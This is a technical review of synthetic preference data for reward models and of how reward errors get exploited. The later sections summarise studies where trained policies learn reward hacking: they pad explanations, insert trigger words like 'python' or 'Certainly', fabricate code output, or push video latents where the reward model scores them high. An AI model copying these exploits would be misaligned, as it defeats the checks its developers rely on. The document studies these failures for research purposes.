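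The first theorem concerns the label of a synthetic pair. Let $r^*$ be the best possible reward head, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss on the preference distribution. If $e^+$ and $e^-$ are a real pair, and $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ are the synthetic versions of those same two embeddings, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - 2L_r\,(L_g t_\delta + \epsilon)^{a}$$

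Here $\epsilon$ is the largest reconstruction error, $L_g$ limits how fast the decoder's output can change, and $L_r$ and $a$ (at most 1) limit how fast the score can change. The term $t_\delta$ bounds the length of the noise, and is about 6.4 times the noise's standard deviation in 16 dimensions with $\delta = 0.05$. Under the theorem, a wide gap in scores remains after small movements of both embeddings.

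How wide the gap must be is unknown, because Tao and colleagues don't estimate $L_r$ or $L_g$. They report a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.83, so reconstruction alone moves a typical embedding by about 0.9. If the score could change by 1 per unit of distance, moving both embeddings that far could reduce the gap by 1.8, and the gap averages 2.86 for real pairs. The measured reduction was much smaller. When a head trained on 100,000 pairs stood in for $r^*$, the synthetic pairs had an average gap of 2.64, and 93.9% of them kept the original order.

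Both the theorem and this check use a reward head, not people, to determine whether synthetic pairs are labeled correctly. The head that best predicts judges' choices shares their biases, such as a preference for long answers, so a synthetic pair that preserves such a bias counts as correct. The theorem also covers only pairs whose two embeddings come from the same real pair, so it doesn't apply when LENS matches a synthetic embedding with a new partner.

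The second theorem claims that enough synthetic data reduces the reward head's estimation error, its expected loss minus that of $r^*$. The proof compares upper bounds on that error with and without synthetic data. With $N$ real pairs and an augmented set $k$ times as large, the ratio of the two bounds is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, N^{1/2-p}$$

The first term falls as the dataset grows. The second comes from the bias of the synthetic data. Here $\rho$ is the size of that bias relative to the ordinary sampling error, and $p$ is the rate at which reconstruction improves with more data. Synthesis lowers the bound if the ratio is below 1, and a large enough $k$ can achieve this when $\rho N^{1/2-p} < 1$.

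The researchers estimated $p$ at 0.26, and their other constants give $\rho \approx 0.37$. They conclude that synthesis helps with more than about 66 real pairs, but they reversed the inequality. Because $N^{0.24}$ grows with $N$, the condition holds only with fewer than about 66 pairs. With the 1,000 pairs of the main experiments, the ratio approaches 1.9 as $k$ grows, and no value of $k$ above 1 brings it below 1. The theorem therefore can't explain why LENS worked, but it doesn't prove that LENS raises the error, since a looser upper bound can go with a smaller true error.

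The researchers fitted the constants to measured losses on held-out human preferences. For 1,000 real pairs, the fitted curves give an excess loss of about 0.49 without synthetic data and 0.81 with twofold augmentation. The second figure alone exceeds 0.69, the loss from giving every response the same score. If the fits are accurate, the head's probabilities became worse than coin-flip predictions while its choices improved. That could happen if the head grew more overconfident, which the fully certain labels on the synthetic pairs would encourage. But the fits may be poor, and Tao and colleagues report neither calibration error nor Brier scores, so the effect of LENS on calibration remains unmeasured.

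### How far to trust the gold scores

A high score from a reward model doesn't show that people would agree with it. If Skywork and the LENS head share a mistaken bias, such as favoring confident wording, choosing responses that fit the bias counts as an improvement. The paper also gives no gold score for a random choice among the 16 responses or for the best one, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap between them the rise from 1.43 to 2.20 closes.

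A second test used GPT-4 as the judge instead of Skywork. Two reward models, one trained with LENS and one with synthetic text, each selected the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 new HH-RLHF prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on each set of selections. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the LENS selections 61% of the time, which makes it less likely that LENS's advantage is specific to Skywork's scoring. No model was trained on the original reward head's selections, so the test doesn't show how much either kind of synthetic data helped.

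In both tests, the candidates were responses that a language model was already likely to write. Tao and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which would have been a harder test.

It is also unclear which pairs the head trained on. As printed, the pairing formula combines every preferred embedding with every rejected one, across all prompts. With one synthetic copy of each embedding, 1,000 real pairs would become 4 million, and only 4,000 of those would compare responses to the same prompt. The rest would compare scores that have no common zero point. But 4 million pairs doesn't fit the paper's description of datasets two to eight times the original size, so the actual procedure was probably different, and the appendix doesn't specify it. The released code is deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*. Its instructions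 mention a step that generates "noisy sample pairs", which suggests that pairs stay together, but they don't give the matching rule.

The example command in the same instructions selects 50,000 samples but sets a training size of 1,000, without explaining which network each number applies to. If the autoencoder had learned from 50,000 labeled examples and the baseline head from 1,000, the comparison would be unfair, because the separation term uses the labels. The paper's appendix suggests otherwise, since it reports the autoencoder's error in the main experiments for 1,000 pairs. The example's settings also differ from the published ones, including in the size of the head and the noise. (The paper itself gives 0.01 as the variance of the noise in one place and as its standard deviation in another.) A replication would have to settle these points first.

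There seems to be no independent replication of LENS so far, and no published test of mixup or SMOTE on a language reward model. *MergeMix* (2025) does something similar for vision-language models, training them with a ranking loss on mixed images. Several large models and human experts scored images mixed at different ratios, and nearly all gave higher scores at higher ratios.

### Synthetic pairs that people can read

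Most synthetic preference data is text, which costs more to produce but can be read and checked. *RRM* (2024) creates new pairs from existing responses. It combines each original example with two randomly chosen ones, giving three prompts and six responses, which can form 45 combinations of one prompt and two responses. Each combination is labeled according to whether each response belongs to the prompt, to keep the reward model from relying on features unrelated to the prompt. *RRM* mixes prompts deliberately and has a rule for labeling the results, unlike the LENS formula, in which the preferred embedding is always the winner.

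*RMBoost* (2024) instead has a language model write pairs of responses that differ in intended ways, such as helpfulness or completeness. Because the difference is planned, the label should contain less noise than one assigned afterwards. In tests with three datasets and four reward models, this method worked better than other ways of generating synthetic preferences.

A developer must also decide which real pairs to augment. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, concentrate on pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores. If $\Delta_i$ is the score gap for pair $i$, its share of the paraphrasing budget is

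$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\tau|\Delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau|\Delta_j|}}$$

A small language model paraphrases the preferred and rejected responses, and each paraphrase gets the same label as its original. The reward model then trains on the enlarged set, and the process repeats with updated gaps.

The argument for this approach is that close pairs determine the weights most precisely. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the two responses. It is 0.25 for a tie and only 0.007 for a gap of 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that adding close pairs can increase the average curvature in every direction if the synthetic pairs are varied enough and all original pairs have wider gaps than the synthetic ones. They acknowledge that the second condition is a simplification, since the method starts from original pairs with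 narrow gaps. Curvature also doesn't depend on which response the label favors, so the proof doesn't show that the labels are right, and judges presumably disagree most about close pairs.

Unlike the LENS experiments, these experiments included reinforcement learning. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs per dataset plus paraphrases, then optimized two small language models against the reward models. They used a third model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to compare the resulting policies. The alternatives were paraphrasing all pairs equally and West-of-N, which builds each synthetic pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of many responses.

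| Policy and dataset | MARS win rate against West-of-N | Against equal paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, HH-RLHF | 52% | 51% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 54% | 58% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, UltraFeedback | 55% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HH-RLHF | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 52% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, UltraFeedback | 54% | 52% |

MARS won every comparison, but often by margins small enough to be due to chance. Its settings may explain the narrow margins over equal paraphrasing, because they spread the paraphrases almost evenly across pairs. With $\tau = 0.1$, a tied pair gets only 1.65 times as many paraphrases as a pair with a reward gap of 5, where the reward model already gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred. A revised version of *MARS* (2026) adds a second criterion, the difference in meaning between the two responses, and reports gains on RewardBench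 and AlpacaEval.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the same targeting could guide changes to hidden states, such as randomly switching off network units. They tested only paraphrases, so their results don't show whether off-manifold points near a tie would help.

### Cropping a robot's behavior

Researchers in robotics have trained reward models on synthetic preferences and then measured the true reward of the resulting policy, which is easier to do in a simulator than with text. In *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), a scripted teacher compares two clips of a simulated robot and prefers the one with the higher true reward. The method then cuts a shorter clip at random from each and keeps the label. The two shorter clips have the same length because the reward model adds up its scores over time. The reward model also labels additional pairs of clips when it assigns at least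 99% probability to one clip being preferred.

SURF matched an agent trained directly on the true reward using 400 comparisons on a task that involves opening a window. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500. In a separate experiment with a walking robot and 100 comparisons, cropping improved the policy both with and without the self-labeled pairs.

The same experiment tested two ways of altering the numbers that describe the robot's state. Multiplying them by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, though less than cropping. Adding Gaussian noise made the policy worse. Noise can produce combinations of positions and speeds that the simulator never would, whereas a crop contains only states the robot passed through. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, so its size may have been the problem.

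A crop can still have a wrong label. If a robot walks well and then falls, the teacher may reject the clip because of the fall, and a crop that ends before the fall will carry an undeserved rejection. Such errors probably did less damage in this setup because the teacher kept comparing new clips as the policy changed, and so could correct overestimates, and because the reward model could only score each step between −1 and 1. A language reward model with an unbounded linear head and a fixed set of judgments has neither safeguard.

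### Interpolation in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past behavior and can't try anything new during training. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) compares ways of interpolating between examples in this setting. Each example consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and most of the methods average all four. The researchers trained an algorithm called ANQ on 10% of the usual data for twelve robot tasks. Dividing the total scores by twelve gives these averages.

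| Augmentation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.1 |
| Mixup with random partners | 32.0 |
| Manifold Mixup, in the policy network | 6.9 |
| Gaussian noise on states | 43.8 |
| Interpolation toward the previous or next step | 51.6 |
| Interpolation toward the nearest state in the dataset | 51.7 |
| None, with all the data | 70.8 |

The choice of partner seems to matter more than the strength of mixing. Ordinary mixup lowered the score by more than a quarter, even though it gave the partner a random weight with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so most mixtures were close to one parent in relative terms. The methods that used neighbors capped the weight at 0.2 and raised the score by 17%. Gao and colleagues also derived a bound on the error in the learned dynamics that grows with the distance between an original state and its synthetic version.

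Mixup sometimes helped, raising the score from 41.4 to 60.9 on one dataset of moderately good walking, though interpolating toward the nearest state raised it to 79.2. Mixup lowered scores most on datasets that included expert behavior. For example, a hopping robot's score dropped from 104.9 to 59.2. Manifold Mixup improved the score slightly on two datasets of random behavior but almost completely prevented learning on datasets of better behavior.

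Neighbor interpolation also helped more when data was scarce. Gao and colleagues combined it with another algorithm, TD3BC, and found that interpolating each state with the nearest one raised the score from 34.1 to 53.6 when they used 2% of the hopping data. With all the data, the score rose only from 59.0 to 59.6.

These robots have states of 11 to 17 numbers, about as many as a LENS code. But when steps are averaged, the mixed action may not lead from the mixed state to the mixed next state, so the agent can learn incorrect dynamics as well as incorrect rewards. Averaged responses can't cause this problem because a reward head doesn't predict what happens next, so random mixing may do it less harm.

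## Which reward errors does policy optimization exploit?

Policy optimization exploits errors that give bad responses high scores, provided the policy can learn to write such responses. Random errors, and errors that only lower scores, mostly slow learning, although heavy noise can also make the final policy worse. The share of wrong rewards is therefore a poor predictor of how much the errors harm the policy. Most controlled experiments use programmatic verifiers, which check an answer and return a reward. There is less evidence on learned reward models.

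### The rise and fall of the gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against a learned reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The small models' scores were the proxy reward, and the large model's scores were the gold reward. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. This pattern is called reward overoptimization.

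Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, with separate values for each method. With best-of-$n$ selection, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

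The same thing happens with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using a small language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger language model, serving as the gold judge, graded the same answers. On a separate benchmark, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

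Independent noise in the reward can't easily explain such a fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise with mean zero, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with proxy reward $s$, the average gold reward is

$$\mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var(gold)}}{\mathrm{Var(gold)}+\mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean gold reward. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. The improvement is smaller than it looks, but it never becomes a loss. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, though they allow that noise with some other distribution could also cause it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

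### How much random error costs

A programmatic verifier typically gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. Let $\rho^+$ be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $\rho^-$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

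$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Common reinforcement learning methods sample several answers to each question and subtract the group's average reward, so learning depends on how rewards differ within the group, not on their absolute level. Without errors, correct answers earn 1 more than wrong ones. If the reward model misgrades 20% of each kind, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, which leaves 60% of the signal. At 50%, both kinds earn the same on average, so no signal remains. Many methods also divide by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the signal further.

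Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed this case mathematically and tested it on programming tasks. As they had predicted, accuracy improved when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, noise mainly changes how long learning takes while $J$ is positive.

Real training runs tolerate noise less reliably than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, most of them from verifiers. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed ($J = 0.2$), compared with 75.9% without noise. Yet Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed ($J = 0.4$), where the theory predicts only slower learning.

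Reward errors also do more harm when they are scattered across individual answers than when they affect whole groups. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered the best validation reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of answer groups lowered it by less than 2 points. In a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Longer training may not recover such losses, because with that penalty the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$. False positives also did somewhat more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. At $J = 0.3$, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

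These results may not generalize to other model families, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 21.4 points, even though $J$ was zero. This may have happened because the model had already seen the test questions, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

### Random labels and learned reward models

With a learned reward model, random mistakes by judges don't reach the policy directly. They enter the training labels, where a large enough dataset can average them out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest gold reward a developer can reach, measured as a gain over the starting policy, grows roughly as

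$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed Kullback-Leibler divergence. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. It also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimizing early.

Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The gain still grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though the fit was slightly looser. A similar growth pattern doesn't mean the gains were equally large. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and chose the amount of optimization that gave the highest gold reward.

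A trained reward model always gives the same response the same score, so its remaining errors are not random. They may still follow no pattern that a policy can learn, but the systematic label errors that interpolation introduces may well follow one.

### Building errors into an exact checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested which patterns of reward error harm training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and built specific errors into that program. They trained two open models for 500 steps with each faulty verifier and measured their true accuracy on new sums.

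| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
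| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% of the sums, so rewarding the word "python" made them far worse.

False negatives mostly delay learning because a correct answer can still earn a reward if the model writes it differently. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words that caused errors in the program's language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic. But a delay can still hurt performance. With half of all correct answers rejected at random, OLMo was 13.5 points behind at the end of training. If a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the model has nothing to learn from and can't improve on that topic.

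Systematic false positives let a policy earn reward without a correct answer. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so subtracting the group average left zero and learning stopped. Accuracy plateaued but didn't collapse, because training toward nearly correct answers doesn't make a model unlearn arithmetic.

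"Certainly" also led to a plateau, since a model can add the word to an otherwise sound solution. "Python" led to collapse because the models wrote code and made up its output, giving −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Training rewarded this behavior, which replaced the step-by-step calculation that had worked.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value led to fewer verifier errors at the start but lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost normally. A made-up answer then earned about 0.5 on average, while a correct one earned 1.

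Occasional checks by an exact verifier helped. Checking every tenth step mostly reduced a plateau to a delay, but preventing collapse required checking every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

The errors in these experiments were artificial and the task was simple, but policies also learn to exploit false positives in real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to approve generic openings. After a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were only "Thought Process:". By contrast, incomplete unit tests for programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems, apparently because the policy did not learn a general way to trigger the tests' errors.

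### Which triggers a policy learns

To explain why some triggers lead to collapse and others to a plateau, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y), \qquad A^*(y) = \frac{r^*(y) - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $r^*$ is the reward from the exact verifier. If half the answers in every group are correct, each correct answer has a true advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger whose outputs are correct 60% of the time then has a conditional advantage of 0.2. The conditional advantage is positive when outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others, and negative when they tend to be worse.

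They then trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Before training, the phrase appeared in 5 to 15% of the model's outputs. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
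| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, whether common or rare, spread and led to a plateau. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", for instance, the model kept repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared and did no harm.

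The verifier gives a rare phrase the same reward as a common one, so rarity probably matters because of timing. The phrase earns far more reward than an honest attempt while the model is bad at arithmetic, but adds little once the model gets most sums right. A rare phrase may not come up often enough before then to be reinforced.

An error that one policy exploits can be harmless for another. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally with the verifier that had ruined the other two models. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward alone whether an error is exploitable.

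### Selection error and signed gap

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting in which a program can calculate the true reward of each response, which is impossible in most settings. Their models explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request described by ten features. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward is high if an explanation cites those features and few others.

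The study measures a faulty verifier in two ways before training. Its selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as one half. Its signed gap is the average of its score minus the true reward. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Adding 0.3 to every score would make a perfect verifier optimistic but leave its selection error at zero.

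For a verifier with random yes-or-no errors, selection error and $J$ contain the same information. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it prefers the wrong one with probability $\rho^+\rho^-$ and scores them equally with probability $\rho^+(1-\rho^-) + (1-\rho^+)\rho^-$. Counting half of the ties gives

$$\text{selection error} = \frac{\rho^+ + \rho^-}{2} = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

Two error rates of 20% therefore mean a selection error of 0.2.

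The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each cited or uncited feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
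| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks whether the deciding features are cited, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The verifier checks whether the cited features settle the decision. It scores padded explanations too high, because citing eight features when three would do still settles the decision. The policy learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the verifier's average score on new cases ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

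Errors that preserved the ranking did little or no harm. One verifier lacked an access rule, and by the end its scores were 0.3 to 0.4 too low. The policies trained on it still reached final true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact verifier. A language model judge that had a selection error of 0.090 and scored slightly too low also did no measurable harm, with a final true reward of 0.865.

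Selection error alone doesn't predict how much damage a verifier does. The verifier that checks only the decision ranks explanations no better than chance, but it soon gave every answer full marks, so 137 of its 150 training steps gave the policy no learning signal. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differed. After this adjustment, each unit of selection error did about 2.3 times as much damage with optimistic verifiers as with pessimistic ones.

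The difference is less clear in the final true rewards. Misreading 15% of the features lowered true reward about as much as the padding did, even though its selection error was lower. That much noise is severe, since it affects about 80% of explanations, but the result shows that errors can do harm even if no policy exploits them.

The study is small. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, the main results come from 96 test cases, and several verifiers had only one run. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the verifier that rewarded padding again did damage in all ten runs, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original. They tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it. Optimistic errors were again more harmful per unit of selection error, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval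 runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

An error in the reward can only affect training if it changes what the policy learns to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used this idea to classify errors. In the simplest case they analyze, the logit of an output $y$, which is the quantity that determines its probability, changes at the rate

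$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its proxy reward, and $\bar r$ the policy's average proxy reward. An output thus gains probability fastest if it is both likely and better rewarded than average.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | a bad output scores higher than the best one | the policy can learn to produce the bad output |
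| Harmful | a bad but likely output scores above average | the policy can get stuck on it for a long time |
| Benign | a wrong score is still below average | the output generally doesn't gain probability |
| Benign | a wrong score goes to a very unlikely output | almost none within a limited training time |
| Beneficial | a mediocre but likely output gets a low score | the policy can reach the best output sooner |

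Surprisingly, some underestimates of reward can speed up learning. In a simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With these true rewards, the policy first moved almost entirely to the mediocre output, which was more likely at the start, and stalled there. With the mediocre output's reward changed to −1, the policy went straight to the best one. This is one reason why pessimistic training need not do harm, although underestimating the best output is still harmful.

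The result about unlikely outputs has a precise form. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of outputs $Z$, by at most $\Delta$. Let $B$ be the length of the longest feature vector. The policies trained on the two rewards stay within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$ if the initial probability of $Z$ is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

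Time $T$ here is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. With $\Delta$ and $B$ equal to 1 and $\epsilon$ equal to 0.01, the set must have a probability below about one in a million when $T$ is 1, and below about 4 in 100 billion when $T$ is 2. The guarantee weakens extremely fast as training continues, so it is consistent with the finding that long optimization leads a policy to produce responses it almost never produced before.

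The theory covers a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested the ideas on learned reward models. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model for the gold scores. They adjusted ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right, to ignore mistakes where the worse response still scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

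In the tests with real reward models, giving less weight to responses the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently improve the prediction, so these tests give little direct support to the result about unlikely outputs.

### A generator that can reach the reward model's input

Some video generators work on latents, which are compressed numerical versions of videos, and decode them into images only at the end. A reward model can score these latents directly, which saves the compute needed for decoding. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained such a reward model on human preferences, froze it, and optimized the video generator Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B against it. This led to what they call latent reward hacking.

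Without a further restriction, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos were blurry by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Adding a loss that kept the generator close to real videos slowed the process.

| Training step | Reward | Motion in videos | Image quality | Score of generated latents | Score of real latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 0.666 | 0.551 |
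| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 0.753 | 0.554 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 0.781 | 0.540 |

Scores for real videos hardly changed, so a developer who tested the reward model only on real data would have noticed nothing. Meanwhile, the generated latents had gathered in a separate region where the reward model had no training examples and gave uniformly high scores. Only 1.3% of a latent's nearest neighbors in the reward model's feature space came from the other group, real or generated.

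The exact size of the decline is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 67.1 for motion and 60.0 for image quality at step 500. By those figures, motion had barely declined but image quality had fallen much further. In both sets of figures, the videos got worse in some respect while the reward model kept scoring them highly.

Su and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward head throughout generator training, without new human judgments. Before each generator update, the head took ten training steps on pairs of good and bad real videos and on pairs that ranked the generator's latest videos below preferred real ones. They also changed the generator's objective to give no additional reward for scoring above a matching real video. The generator's total score on a standard video benchmark rose from 83.96 to 84.92, and the reward head no longer scored generated latents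 far above real ones.

A video generator can exploit such a reward model especially easily, because the gradient of the reward shows how to change each number in the latent. A language model has to output discrete tokens, so it can't move an embedding freely.

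## What do these findings predict for reward models trained on synthetic features?

How a developer builds synthetic pairs should matter more than whether the points are off the manifold. With a linear reward head, mixing whole preference pairs should hardly change which response scores higher, but it should make the model overconfident. Adding noise or points whose reward is pushed down should act much like an ordinary penalty on large weights. Heads with hidden layers and synthetic comparisons between different prompts should cause worse errors, especially under long optimization. No experiment has tested these predictions on a language reward model. The derivations and worked examples below are inferences, and only results attributed to a named study are findings.

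### A linear head and a mixed pair

Let $d$ be the preferred embedding minus the rejected one, so that a linear head gives the pair the margin $m = w^\top d$ and the loss $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$. A developer mixes two pairs, using the same weight $\lambda$ for the preferred and the rejected responses. Then

$$m_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)m_1 + \lambda m_2, \qquad \ell(m_{\text{mix}}) \le (1-\lambda)\,\ell(m_1) + \lambda\,\ell(m_2)$$

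The equality holds because the head is linear, and the inequality holds because the loss is convex. For example, two pairs with margins of 3 and −1 have losses of 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68. An equal mixture of the two has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

A linear head that fits the real pairs well fits their mixtures at least as well on average, so the mixtures can't rule out a good head. They mainly smooth the data, because averaging the differences from two pairs cancels some of what is specific to each pair and keeps what they share.

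Averaging also cancels disagreement among judges. Suppose a single feature distinguishes the responses, and judges prefer the response that has it in 80% of pairs. Logistic regression on these pairs gives the feature a weight of log 4, about 1.39, and the head correctly predicts 80%. If the head is trained instead on equal mixtures of two random pairs, judges preferred the feature in both original pairs in 64% of mixtures and its absence in both in 4%. In the other 32%, the differences cancel, so these mixtures don't affect the weight. The best weight is then log 16, about 2.77, and the head predicts 94% instead of 80%. Training on equal numbers of real and mixed pairs gives 86%.

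The remedy is again to swap the responses in a random half of the pairs before mixing, which brings the prediction in this example back to exactly 80%.

Noise has the opposite effect because it spreads out the margins, which raises a convex loss on average. Adding independent noise with variance $s^2$ to every coordinate of both embeddings increases the loss by approximately $p(1-p)\,s^2\|w\|^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This penalizes large weights, most heavily for pairs with $p$ near $1/2$.

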